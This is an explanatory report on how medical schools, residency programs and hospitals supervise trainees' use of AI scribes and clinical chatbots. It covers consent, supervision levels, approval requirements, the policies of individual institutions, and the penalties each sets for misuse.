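# Oversight of medical trainees who use AI in patient care: rules, supervisor sign-off, responsibility and unapproved tools

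## What are AI documentation tools, and how are trainees supervised?

AI documentation tools are programs that write the record of a patient's care or help a clinician write it. The best known is the AI scribe, or ambient scribe, which records or listens to a visit and drafts the note. Hospitals introduced these tools to cut the time doctors spend typing. In a teaching hospital, though, many of the people who write notes are still in training.

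These trainees include medical students, who have not yet graduated, and residents, who are graduated doctors working under supervision for several years while they learn a specialty. Hospitals count residents by postgraduate year, so a first-year resident is a PGY1. The term "resident" also includes fellows, who stay on for subspecialty training. The supervising physician is a fully qualified doctor who is responsible for the patient and for the trainee's work. US hospitals call this doctor an attending, while many clinics use the term preceptor. How well the supervising physician can oversee a trainee's use of AI depends on how the software turns the conversation with the patient into a note, and on how much of the visit the supervisor sees.

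### What a clinical note is for

A clinical note is a dated account of one encounter with a patient. It usually gives the history, the examination findings, the clinician's assessment and the plan. It goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's official computer system for patient records. The next clinician relies on it to decide on treatment, and nurses, consultants and often the patient read it to learn the plan. The billing office uses it to work out the charge, and it can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. An error in the note can therefore affect later clinical decisions, billing and legal liability, according to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how AI scribes work. In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, the family physician Gordon (2026) interviews Eileen Kim, an informatics specialist who worries that other AI tools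 will read the chart and repeat a mistake throughout it.

Trainees write many of these notes because they do much of the work being recorded. On a teaching ward, the trainee commonly takes the history, examines the patient and follows the case from day to day, and so writes the admission note, daily progress notes and discharge summary. Writing notes is also part of the training. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programs, expects residents to show competence in keeping comprehensive, timely and legible records (*Common Program Requirements (Residency)*, 2026). A supervisor who reads a trainee's note also learns something about how the trainee thinks. This leads to the worry that software that writes the note could make trainees lose a skill they have (deskilling) or keep them from ever acquiring it (never-skilling). The note becomes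 final when the supervising physician reviews and signs it, a step called sign-off.

### From the conversation to the signed note

Gordon asks each patient for consent before using an AI scribe. If the patient agrees, Gordon starts a smartphone app and sets the phone on the desk. US recording laws differ by state. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before recording and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient, according to PYMNTS, while the federal privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), has no notice rule specific to AI scribes. Of the 141 British general practitioners in the survey *Ambient AI in primary care* who used a scribe in August 2025, 63% routinely sought consent.

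Next, the microphone captures sound and the device turns it into digital data. The software has no other access to the visit, so a shrug, a visible rash or a thought the doctor keeps private never enters the system. The result is an omission, meaning that something relevant that was said or done in the visit is missing from the note. Doctors adapt by talking more. Dina Capalongo, a Pennsylvania internist in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, now speaks examination findings aloud so that the scribe can document them. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colorectal surgeon, holds some findings back during uncomfortable examinations and records them after the visit to avoid frightening the patient.

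Speech recognition software then converts the audio into a transcript. It calculates which words best fit the sound, and can make mistakes when people talk over each other, speak quickly or use specialist terms. Kuhn cites work on home-health visits in which transcription was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. The software also has to identify who is speaking. If it gets the speaker wrong, the note can be false even when every word is correct. For example, a doctor's question may be recorded as the patient's complaint, or a father's heart attack as the patient's own.

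A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a note. It produces the text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next based on the transcript and formatting instructions. The AI draft is the note before any person has edited it. Because the model condenses the transcript, it can drop details. It can also produce a hallucination, something in the draft that was never said or done. KFF Health News gives the example of a referral to a neurologist that the doctor never mentioned. Other drafts reverse the meaning, so that "I do not have chest pain" becomes "I have chest pain." Gordon had a patient with metastatic cancer who did not accept the diagnosis, and the scribe's note stated that the patient had been misdiagnosed.

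These faults are hard to see because language models write smoothly whether or not the content is right, and nothing in the text shows what was left out. In one simulated test of five products that Kuhn cites, omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors. So the clinician has to check the draft against their memory of the visit and correct it before signing. Gordon reads every draft and nearly always rewrites parts to make the clinical reasoning clearer. A busier or less experienced reader may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

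The signed note stays in the EHR. The audio and transcript are usually stored on the scribe company's servers and contain protected health information (PHI), which is health information that can be linked to a patient and that HIPAA protects. Gordon writes that most companies delete recordings after a set period. Kuhn warns that if a company or hospital keeps them, they can become relevant in litigation, along with the unedited drafts.

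### Four kinds of tool

Some EHR vendors make their own scribes. Epic, the largest US vendor, held more than 42% of the acute care hospital market in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. It released its own scribe, AI Charting, in February 2026. Epic says AI Charting also queues up orders based on the conversation, so the clinician has to check those as well as the note. A built-in scribe can include other companies' technology. Microsoft supplies Epic with transcription technology, according to Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025).

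Separate scribes come from other companies, such as Microsoft, Abridge and Ambience, and a hospital can approve them for its staff. *Beyond human ears* notes that some write straight into the EHR, while others require the clinician to copy the text across. A scribe is an approved tool, whoever built it, if it has been formally authorized for use with patient information, and an unapproved tool if it has not. Unapproved scribes are easy to get. Gordon mentions free apps that a doctor can download, and Rock Health's *Disrupting the disruptor* notes that the physician network Doximity launched a free scribe in 2025. A company's statement that its app complies with HIPAA does not mean that a hospital has allowed its use.

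Unlike documentation tools, clinical question-answering tools answer a clinician's typed questions about drugs or diseases, with references to the medical literature. OpenEvidence, the most widely used in the United States, is free and carries pharmaceutical advertising, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. A general question about a disease needs no patient data, and Mount Sinai's library guide *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool* tells users to keep protected health information out of their questions. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, announced in March 2026 that it would put OpenEvidence inside its electronic health record for physicians, nurses and pharmacists, Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports.

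General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT can turn pasted details of a visit into a plausible note. A trainee who does this through a personal account, without the hospital's authorization, is using an unapproved tool. The account lacks the hospital's agreement on where patient data may go, which is a problem even if the model performs well. Exame reports that in a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* comparison, three general models outscored OpenEvidence and another specialist product on all three tests, though a letter in the same journal later questioned how far those tests supported the conclusions.

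These products increasingly overlap in what they do. OpenEvidence added a scribe in August 2025, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, and Abridge (2026) now offers decision support beside its scribe. A hospital may have approved one function of a product and not another, so a trainee who knows only the product's name does not know whether a particular use is allowed.

### How widely clinicians use them

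By 2025, drafting notes had become the most common use of AI in US hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analyzed answers collected from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025 and estimated that 73% used ambient documentation. About 77% used generative AI (software that produces new text or other content), up from 32% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from outside companies and 61% had tools from their EHR vendor, so many had both.

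These are counts of hospitals, and a hospital can report using a scribe that only some of its clinicians have. This helps explain why experts gave a much lower figure in KFF Health News in January 2026, estimating that about a third of providers had access to one. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians used AI, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* describes the same figure as "awareness or use", which is a looser measure. The answers about single tasks are more informative, with 30% using AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. In Britain, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe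 in August 2025.

In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of 952,008 US clinicians who had used OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that residents and fellows sent 27.2% of physicians' questions. Residents and fellows were heavy users relative to their share of the workforce, with a ratio of 1.84, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data, and the study did not test whether the tool's answers were right.

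### Graded responsibility in residency

The attending remains ultimately responsible for the patient, but under the ACGME requirements every physician shares that responsibility, and residents gain authority and responsibility in steps as their skill grows. The program director and faculty decide how much each resident gets. They have to weigh the resident's training and ability against how sick the patient is and how complex the case is, so the same resident may work under close supervision with one patient and fairly independently with the next. Senior residents may supervise junior ones.

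ACGME defines three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is physically present for the key parts of the encounter or, where the specialty allows it, follows by video or another live link. First-year residents must start at this level. For example, a first-year resident might examine a man with abdominal pain while the attending stands at the bedside.

Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is immediately available to advise and can step in to supervise directly, but is not watching or listening. For example, a second-year resident in the emergency department might assess a woman with a new headache while the attending treats someone two rooms away.

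Under oversight, the supervisor is available to review the encounter and give feedback after care is delivered. For example, a senior resident covering the ward at night adjusts a patient's pain medicine, and the attending reviews the decision in the morning.

None of the three definitions mentions AI, but the level of supervision affects how well an attending can check an AI draft. The attending at the bedside heard the man say when the pain began and can notice if the draft leaves it out. The attending who arrives in the morning has the chart and the resident's account, and can't detect the omission from the note if the resident missed it. A proposed revision of ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)*, posted in September 2026 and due to take effect in July 2028, keeps the three levels and would require each program to have its own written supervision policy.

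### How a student's position differs

Medical students are not yet doctors and have no equivalent of residents' growing independence. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits US medical schools that grant the MD degree, requires that students be appropriately supervised whenever they take part in patient care. LCME's *Functions and Structure* (2026) requires that a student's responsibility suit their level of training and that the supervised activity fall within the supervisor's scope of practice. The school's faculty set the expected level of responsibility.

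New York Medical College (2024) expects its students to be part of the team and to show "individual ownership" of patient care, under supervision. Residents often teach and supervise them day to day, but the school's faculty must provide supervision throughout the required clerkships (the core hospital and clinic rotations). The LCME standards for 2027–28 require schools to teach the appropriate use of AI in diagnosis and patient management, but this requirement does not give a student permission to use a particular tool on a particular patient.

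### Three separate permissions

A trainee who wants to use AI in a patient's care may need permission from three sources. One is the hospital or clinic, which has to approve the tool. Each site decides for itself, so a student who rotates through several may find the same AI scribe allowed at one and forbidden at another. A site's policy may also be unclear. Nearly half of 3,151 physicians in a Doximity survey cited by PYMNTS described their institution's AI policies as "still evolving".

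The school or residency program then has to allow this trainee to use the tool. Even when a tool is approved, some trainees may not have access to it. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville included resident physicians but not medical students when it introduced Microsoft's scribe across its outpatient clinics and emergency department.

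Finally, the supervising physician has to agree to the tool's use in the encounter. A supervisor might refuse because the trainee needs practice writing a history unaided, or because the patient does not speak English and many scribes cannot handle other languages. The patient must also consent, and no approval from the hospital, the program or the supervisor replaces that consent. When one of Gordon's patients declines, Gordon types the notes during the conversation, as before.

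## What may medical students do with AI in clinical work?

Medical schools generally let students use AI to study and to look up general medical questions, but they are much stricter about patient notes. Some keep AI out of notes almost entirely, others allow only tools that the hospital's EHR supports, and at least one lets students use an AI scribe if the supervising physician agrees. US schools had no uniform policy in August 2025, as VanBennekom (2025) noted in *Syllabus Language for Use of AI in Clerkship Curriculum*, a proposal to a curriculum subcommittee at the University of Central Florida. Policies issued or revised since then still differ.

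### Rules on scribes and patient notes

The University of Calgary has one of the strictest rules on AI scribes. The Cumming School of Medicine's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Scribe Policy* (2026), in effect since May 15, 2026, bars medical students from using an AI scribe in clinical settings unless the preceptor requires them to use an approved one because of how the clinic works, or they have a registered disability accommodation for technology that summarizes the encounter. The policy covers any AI tool that helps to create a clinical note, including a chatbot that a student pastes findings into to write the note.

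The neighboring province of Saskatchewan is more permissive. Students there may use an AI scribe during their clerkships if the hospital or clinic has approved it, the supervisor gives explicit permission and the patient consents (Adams, 2025, *Guideline on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clerkship*). The University of Alberta's position is in between. It "strongly discourages" AI for case summaries and for admission, progress and discharge notes, but does not forbid it (*MD Program Statement on AI Use in Clinical Learning Environments*, 2025). The statement is next due for review in 2028.

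The University of British Columbia's *Use of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Clinical Documentation* (2026), approved on January 19, bars medical students from using language models to draft, edit, summarize or rewrite case notes. They may not even use a chatbot to correct a note's grammar. The guideline does not cover AI scribes, which the faculty is still reviewing.

*Usage Policy for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)-Powered Tools*, by Skehan, Chang and Deb, is a draft policy at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts, with no approval or effective date. It would prohibit students from using ambient scribes unless the course director gives permission. Students could still use dictation software that does not rely on generative AI. They could also use AI features in the clinical system that they cannot switch off, such as chart summaries and billing codes, since otherwise a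 student could break the rules just by opening a chart.

Several other US schools tie permission to the EHR. Stanford Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, updated in August 2025, tells students to follow the clinical site's rules and not to use AI for documentation unless the EHR supports it or the clerkship permits it. It is not entirely clear whether a student with an EHR tool also needs the clerkship's permission, but Stanford expects students to check with faculty in any case. The University of Illinois College of Medicine's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Student Academic Work* (2024) is clearer. It requires both EHR support for the tool and explicit permission from course leaders.

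Northwestern University expanded its rule against copying other people's notes in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, to also ban AI-generated notes from outside the EHR, according to the revision history in the Feinberg School of Medicine's *Copy-Paste in the Electronic Medical Record Policy* (2024). The policy's examples of permitted tools were text shortcuts that insert a stock phrase. The American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM), which represents the schools that grant the DO degree, uses nearly the same wording in its template for members, *School of Medicine Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in UME*.

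A rule that allowed little more than stock phrases in 2023 could now let a student use AI to draft the whole note, because Epic has its own scribe. The UVA School of Medicine's *MD Program Policy on Generative AI*, updated in July 2026, explicitly allows this and names two scribes, DAX and Abridge, as examples of tools that the EHR supports. Schools that kept the older examples have not made clear whether they also mean to allow AI-drafted notes.

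The University of Arizona College of Medicine – Tucson's *Policy on Student Use of AI* (2024, revised July 2026) lets students use AI for clinical documentation if the clinical site's policies allow it. The exception is the Doctor & Patient course, where students must write every history and physical (H&P) without AI. The H&P is the full account of a patient's history and examination, and it usually serves as the admission note on a ward. The policy also lists two AI scribes, Freed and Heidi, as HIPAA-compliant, but this does not mean a clinical site has approved them.

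### From exception to sign-off in Calgary

Before using a scribe, a Calgary student who qualifies for an exception must tell the assistant dean that a scribe is required and why, unless the student has a previously approved workplace accommodation. The student must then confirm that the clinical site has approved the tool for patient information and that the tool has been validated for the planned use. If the exception is for an accommodation, the student also needs the preceptor's explicit permission for the encounter.

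The next step is the patient's consent, for which the Cumming School of Medicine published a script in July 2026, the *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement*. It covers what the scribe does, the risk of errors and omissions, and the patient's right to refuse without affecting their care. The speaker also promises to "review, edit, and approve" the note. A student would have to change that line, because the supervising physician has to complete the sign-off. The school supplies separate wording for the patient's record depending on whether the patient agrees, refuses or changes their mind partway through.

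The student sets up the device as the site directs and tries to keep other patients' conversations out of the recording, which is difficult in a shared hospital room. For sensitive visits, such as those about mental or sexual health, the student should consider extra consent safeguards or leave the scribe off. The student then checks and edits the AI draft and discusses the main clinical reasoning with the supervising physician, who reviews and signs the note. The note must record both the patient's consent and the use of a scribe. The student must immediately report any suspected privacy breach or unsafe output to the site and the school.

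### Asking AI for a diagnosis

Schools also disagree about the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The UMass Chan draft forbids students to use AI to generate a differential or a management plan from scratch. Students may still ask OpenEvidence questions about evidence if they cite it, and they must review with the supervising physician any AI output that influences their clinical judgment. VanBennekom's proposal for Central Florida instead recommends AI for generating "exhaustive lists of differential diagnoses" but forbids AI-written history and physical notes (H&Ps) unless a course states otherwise.

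In practice, the rules differ on when a student may consult AI. In Virginia's example, a student who has to answer a clinical question on rounds asks OpenEvidence for the most likely differential in an older man with sudden pain and blurred vision in one eye. Virginia accepts this because the question is generic and the student then reads the primary sources. At UMass Chan, the same question would seem to break the draft rule if the student had not yet thought of any diagnoses. British Columbia considers it a "grey zone" when a fourth-year student uses OpenEvidence to confirm their reasoning, and tells students to ask the course, site or clerkship director when in doubt.

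### How much patient detail is too much

All these schools restrict putting PHI into public chatbots, but their rules on anonymized details differ. Stanford allows a general description, such as a middle-aged woman with worsening asthma and an aspirin allergy, but treats pasting a progress note as a clear privacy violation. Virginia warns that removing the name is not enough, because a rare diagnosis, a date or an image can still identify someone. Under George Washington University's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the MD Program*, adopted in April 2026, a student who pastes a real patient's age, symptoms, laboratory values and imaging findings into a public chatbot violates privacy even without including the name.

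Some schools provide a secure tool instead. At the University of California, San Francisco, students may enter patient information into Versa, the university's own chatbot, but only while working at UCSF Health sites. They can still open Versa at other sites, but not use it with patient data. UCSF's *Bridges Curriculum Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* also bars them from putting de-identified patient data into commercial chatbots.

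### Disclosure and penalties

Arizona requires students to cite AI use in clinical documentation as well as in coursework. Stanford's disclosure rule covers assignments, presentations and scholarly work, but does not mention patient notes. A supervisor will probably read a note differently if they know that software wrote the first draft. One reason students don't disclose AI use is the fear that it will count against them. Under George Washington's guidelines, disclosing permitted use should not lead to discipline.

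Under the AACOM template, a student who uses unauthorized AI for patient notes may fail the clerkship. Northwestern's Feinberg School of Medicine has had the same warning in its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools* (2023). The AACOM template applies only at schools that adopt it, and osteopathic schools write their own rules. For example, Michigan State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy* (2025) prohibits osteopathic students from generating clinical documentation with AI and presenting it as their own work.

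Other schools begin with milder measures. At George Washington, a student who uses an unauthorized app on rounds is usually counseled and has the misuse reflected in their professionalism evaluation, while repeated misuse goes to a committee. At the University of Hawaii's John A. Burns School of Medicine, a student who exposes sensitive information may be retrained or lose access to AI tools, with harsher discipline for gross negligence or repeated violations, according to the school's *Guidelines on Generative AI for Learners* (2025). The *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026), from an international committee convened by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), likewise advises schools to put training ahead of punishment and to keep consequences for serious violations.

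Stanford concedes that it cannot strictly enforce restrictions on AI, and AACOM warns faculty that detection software is unreliable and likely to lead to false accusations. British Columbia has a more practical rule that students may not submit a note they cannot defend aloud to a supervisor. A supervisor can check this on rounds in a few minutes, although a well-prepared student could defend a note that a chatbot wrote.

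| School and status | Default rule for notes | Who can permit AI | Disclosure | Patient information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary (Cumming School of Medicine), in effect May 2026 | No AI scribes, with two exceptions | Preceptor who requires it, or a registered accommodation; the site must approve the tool | Record consent and scribe use in the note | Site-approved tools only | Remediation, professionalism review or discipline; possible action by the site |
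| Saskatchewan (Adams), approved November 2025 | Scribes allowed on conditions | Site and supervisor | Record consent; disclose AI use as required | Site-approved tools only | None listed |
| University of British Columbia, approved January 2026 | No chatbot drafting or editing; scribes under review | Nobody, for chatbot-written notes | No rule for notes | No identifiable information in any AI platform | Academic integrity breach and professionalism lapse |
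| UMass Chan (Skehan and colleagues), draft | No ambient scribes | Course director, within the site's rules | Disclose any AI use in submitted work | Only tools that the school or clinical system approves for it | Academic penalties and sanctions from the site |
| Stanford Medicine, updated August 2025 | No AI notes unless the EHR supports the tool | Clerkship, within the site's rules | Cite substantial use in assignments and scholarly work | None in public tools | Disciplinary action |
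| University of Arizona College of Medicine – Tucson, revised July 2026 | Follow the site's rules; no AI for H&Ps in one course | Clinical site | Cite AI use, including in clinical documentation | Approved, HIPAA-compliant tools; opt out of AI training | Discipline under the honor code |
| AACOM, template for schools | Only tools embedded in the site's EHR | Clinical site, through its EHR | Name the tool and its use in permitted coursework | None in unauthorized public tools | Conduct review; possible clerkship failure |

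### Why schools hold students back

The main reason is that students learn to reason partly by writing notes. Calgary describes reflection and critical thinking as part of documentation, and considers scribes more appropriate later in training. The UMass Chan draft similarly says that AI could disrupt clinical skills if students encounter it without guidance before they have acquired those skills. British Columbia wants the note to represent the student's own reasoning and writing. AACOM values the process of completing academic work as much as the finished product.

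VanBennekom argues that schools must produce graduates who can work without AI, or nobody will be qualified to check the software. American Medical Association policy calls for a "qualified human" to be able to step in when AI influences a clinical decision, and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Stanford similarly holds students accountable for showing clinical skills and reasoning without AI.

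Arizona and Saskatchewan also want AI to support students' reasoning without replacing it, but they emphasize privacy and site approval more. Saskatchewan's guideline also lists benefits, such as better access to current evidence, and leaves it to the supervisor to judge each use.

These are judgments about teaching, and the Calgary, UMass Chan and British Columbia documents cite no studies of learning to support them. They are a better reason to delay students' use of scribes than to ban it until graduation. If Calgary's students follow its rule as written, many will first use a scribe as residents, when they have more patients and less time to learn how to check a draft.

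### One admission note under two policies

Suppose a student on an internal medicine ward is about to admit a man with pneumonia. The hospital has approved an AI scribe, the attending uses it, and the student asks to use it for the admission note.

In Calgary, the student may not use the scribe. The attending would allow it but does not require it, and the student has no accommodation, so neither exception applies. The student takes the history and writes the note unaided. If the attending did require the scribe because the whole team documented that way, the student could notify the assistant dean and follow the steps described above. However, the policy refers to the preceptor's "clinic structure," and an inpatient ward might not count as a clinic, so the student would need to ask the school.

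In Saskatchewan, the student can use the AI scribe once the attending gives explicit permission. Before recording, the student explains to the patient what the scribe does, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives, including not using it. The student documents the patient's consent in the chart. Afterward, both the student and the attending have to review and edit the draft.

Saskatchewan also allows AI-generated text into the official record only through a formally integrated and approved tool, unless the school and the site explicitly approve another way. If users have to copy the draft from the hospital's scribe into the EHR manually, the student needs to find out whether the scribe counts as integrated. In the United States, the attending would also have to meet Medicare's conditions before billing from a student's note.

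### When school and hospital rules differ

When the school's and the hospital's rules differ, one set is usually stricter, and the student can obey both by following it. If the hospital allows AI scribes and the school does not, for instance, the student can write the note unaided. George Washington University requires its students to comply with each site's restrictions.

Students face a conflict when the hospital requires something that the school forbids. Calgary's exception for preceptors who require a scribe covers the most likely case, as does UMass Chan's allowance for AI features that students cannot switch off. For other conflicts, Calgary and Saskatchewan both tell students to follow the clinical site's requirements and ask for guidance. One clerkship at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai has a similar rule. Its students may not use AI for patient notes without written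 authorization, but the health system's policy governs if it conflicts with the clerkship's, according to the school's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

The hospital and the school can also penalize a student separately. AAMC's *Uniform Clinical Training Affiliation Agreement* (2019), a model contract between medical schools and the hospitals that host their students, lets the hospital request the removal of a student who is not performing adequately. Most hospitals insist on this right because they are responsible for their patients. The school is responsible for the student's education and may have to provide due process before it removes the student from the program. A student could therefore lose a placement over an AI-written note before the school has decided whether they broke its rules.

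### Disability accommodations

Some students cannot write notes without technology, for example because of a hand injury or a condition that affects memory. Calgary's scribe policy is unusual in addressing this situation. A student's accommodation must specifically call for technology that summarizes the encounter, and the student still needs an approved tool and the patient's consent. The policy does not cover what happens if the preceptor refuses to allow a scribe that the student needs. George Washington's guidelines require faculty to maintain reasonable accommodations whether or not a course uses AI, but they do not address scribes in this context.

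Dictation software is a more established accommodation. In *Standardized language for clinical accommodations in U.S. undergraduate medical training*, Dhanani, Rastogi and Sullivan (2025) asked panels of disability experts, disability staff and medical students with disabilities to agree on standard wording over several rounds. The participants approved wording that gives a student dictation software for notes and access to workstations that have it. They dropped a proposal for a device to record personal memos about a patient encounter, which students would destroy after writing the note.

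Students who use dictation software, unlike those who use a scribe, still decide what goes into the first draft, so an accommodation for dictation does not automatically cover a scribe. Similar product names make the two easy to confuse. Dragon Medical One, which the panels considered as an example, is dictation software, while Dragon Copilot is one of the scribes that the UMass Chan draft prohibits.

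Arranging any of this takes time because both the school and the clinical site have to be ready. *Accommodations for Medical Students* tells students to forward their accommodation letters to clerkship directors and coordinators. The University of Vermont's *Anticipating Accommodations in A Clinical Rotation* advises students to contact the disability coordinator as early as possible, since arrangements at sites outside Burlington may take longer. A student who waits until the first day on the ward may find that the hospital has not yet approved the software.

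## What may residents do with AI, and who decides?

Residents are usually allowed to do more with AI than medical students, though often not from their first day. Residency policies in the United States and Canada generally let a resident use an AI scribe once the hospital or clinic has approved the tool and the program or supervisor agrees that the resident is ready. The policies differ on who judges readiness and on what basis. ACGME, the accreditor of US residencies, has set no rule on when residents may start, so hospitals and programs decide.

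### A schedule by month of training

The family medicine residency at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, bases its rules on residents' time in training. Under Queen's Family Medicine's *Use of AI Scribes by Resident Trainees Policy* (2026), approved in February, first-year residents write all their notes themselves to build their skills in interviewing, reasoning and writing. They may look at AI-written examples if a preceptor discusses these with the residents afterward.

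From month 13 to month 18, residents may work from an AI draft of the visit note. The resident must verify and edit the draft, and the preceptor reviews it. From month 19 to the end of the two-year program, the policy allows "full integration" with preceptor oversight. It does not define that phrase, so it is unclear what a resident may do in month 19 that was not allowed in month 18. It could mean that the preceptor no longer has to review every note.

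The policy matches each stage to benchmarks, such as accurate and timely notes in the first year and independent management of patients by the end. In practice, though, each stage begins in a set month. The main exception is for residents on remediation, a formal plan to bring their work up to standard, who may not use a scribe at all. Misusing a scribe can itself lead to remediation, and the program can withdraw the "privilege" of using one whenever it considers this necessary.

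Under the schedule, preceptors also have to teach residents how to use the particular scribe, give feedback and report concerns to the site director. A resident's scribe use counts in formal assessments and in field notes, the short written observations that preceptors make of residents' work. The program justifies its caution partly with an estimate that 93% of AI-written chart summaries contain errors, mostly omissions, but gives no source for it.

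The schedule applies only to family medicine residents' use of scribes. Queen's University's *Position Statement and Guiding Principles for the Responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies if one of these residents asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, or if a resident in another specialty uses a scribe. It covers every residency at the university and has no timetable. Residents must use approved platforms, and supervisors should make sure that AI does not bypass critical safety checks. The university also expects residents to learn how to oversee AI output, including when to override it.

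### Approval from the supervisor

Western University in London, Ontario, also does not let first-year family medicine residents use AI scribes. Under its *AI Scribe Policy*, residents in later years need the supervising physician's explicit approval beforehand. The supervisor has to consider the resident's competence, the nature of the clinical work and the possible effect on patient care. A supervisor could therefore allow a scribe for routine blood pressure visits but refuse it for a first psychiatric assessment.

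The resident must also be in good standing, which the residency program committee determines, and must be meeting all the benchmarks that the competency committee sets for their stage of training. Dictation is exempt, and residents may use it from the start.

After agreeing, the supervisor must monitor how the resident uses the scribe. They also remain the "most responsible physician", the Canadian term for the doctor with overall responsibility for a patient, and must ensure that the documentation is accurate. The policy does not specify whether one approval covers a single visit or a whole rotation, which matters because a supervisor in a busy clinic may agree once and not think about it again for days.

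### Hospital rules that leave the timing to programs

A large teaching hospital may run dozens of residencies, and a surgeon's operative note has little in common with a psychiatrist's record of an interview. Institution-wide policies tend to set limits for everyone and let each program decide when its residents may start using AI.

At Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), residents may use only tools that the university has approved for patient care or documentation. OHSU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Graduate Medical Education* (2026) also allows a program to withhold an approved tool until a resident reaches milestones it has set in advance. The policy does not specify the milestones, so an internal medicine program could require a series of sound admission notes, while another program could let residents use an approved AI scribe on their first day.

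Faculty at OHSU must review AI-assisted documentation promptly, whatever the resident's year. The university also expects residents to tell their team and supervisors when AI produced something they are presenting, such as a differential diagnosis. Otherwise, an attending on rounds might credit the resident with reasoning that came from the software. Residents are also supposed to develop their clinical skills both with and without AI.

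When OHSU residents work at another hospital, that hospital's rules determine which tools they may use, but their own program's rules still apply. A resident whose program withholds scribes therefore apparently could not use one at the other hospital, even if everyone else there does.

UnityPoint Health in Des Moines, Iowa, leaves more to the program director. Its *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence in GME*, approved in June 2025, lets the director or a delegate decide "if, when, and how" residents and medical students use language models and AI scribes that the institution has already approved. The policy does not cover drug interaction warnings built into the EHR or established reference works such as UpToDate.

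Each UnityPoint program must report every year on its use of AI and the effects. The committee that receives the reports oversees AI's effects on learning, the clinical environment and well-being. The reports could alert the institution to problems it did not foresee when it approved a tool. However, the policy does not specify what to measure, so one program might report hours saved and another complaints.

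UnityPoint also requires a physician to review and complete the record of every encounter that a language model documents. Residents are physicians, so this requirement alone does not guarantee that an attending has read the note. OHSU's policy is stronger on this point because it requires faculty review.

*Residents and Fellows*, guidance from Western Michigan University's medical school (WMed), states that before using some AI tools independently, residents may have to show that they understand what the tool can and cannot do, can interpret its output, and know its risks and biases. The benchmarks at Queen's instead cover note-writing and clinical reasoning. WMed also requires disclosure when AI contributes meaningfully to a note or clinical decision.

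The John A. Burns School of Medicine in Hawaii has one policy for students and residents, with no stages. Residents may not enter patient information into an AI platform unless the platform has been cleared for that use, for example through an agreement with the university. A resident who wants to use such a platform first asks the supervising faculty. If a resident misuses AI, the program director, faculty and clinical competency committee review it as a breach of professionalism. That committee also assesses residents' progress, so pasting a patient's history into a public chatbot could affect that assessment as well as the resident's access to AI.

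| Policy | When a resident may start | Who decides | Who checks the draft | Possible result of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's Family Medicine, February 2026 | Month 13, unless on remediation | Program, through its schedule | Resident and preceptor | Remediation or restrictions |
| Western University, undated | Second year, if in good standing and meeting benchmarks | Supervising physician | Resident and preceptor, "as appropriate" | Loss of scribe use, academic review or other action |
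| OHSU, February 2026 | When the program allows it | Program, from tools OHSU has approved | Resident and faculty | Corrective or disciplinary action |
| UnityPoint Health, June 2025 | When the program allows it | Program director or delegate | A physician | Disciplinary action for using an unapproved product |
| WMed, undated | For some tools, after showing competence with AI | Program leadership may set requirements | Resident, under faculty supervision | None listed |
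| John A. Burns School of Medicine, May 2025 | No set stage | Faculty and school, for platforms that handle patient data | The user | Professionalism review |

### How a US hospital divides the decision

A US institution that sponsors several residencies has a graduate medical education committee. At OHSU and UnityPoint, this committee approved the institution's AI policy. ACGME is revising its rules for these institutions, and the changes would take effect in July 2027 if its board approves them. According to ACGME's *Summary and Impact of Major Requirement Revisions* (2026), the revised rules would require the committee to approve new and revised policies on residency training. In an institution with several programs, at least two residents chosen by their peers would have a vote, so residents would have some say in the rules on their own use of AI.

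The same proposal would bar the committee from discussing identifiable information about a resident's performance. The committee could decide that residents need to reach a milestone before using a scribe, but the program would still judge whether a particular resident had reached it.

Each program's existing clinical competency committee could make this judgment. The committee has at least three faculty members, reviews residents' assessments at least twice a year, and advises the program director on each resident's progress. It uses ACGME's Milestones, which describe how residents' abilities in each specialty should develop toward independent practice.

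### A search for national guidance

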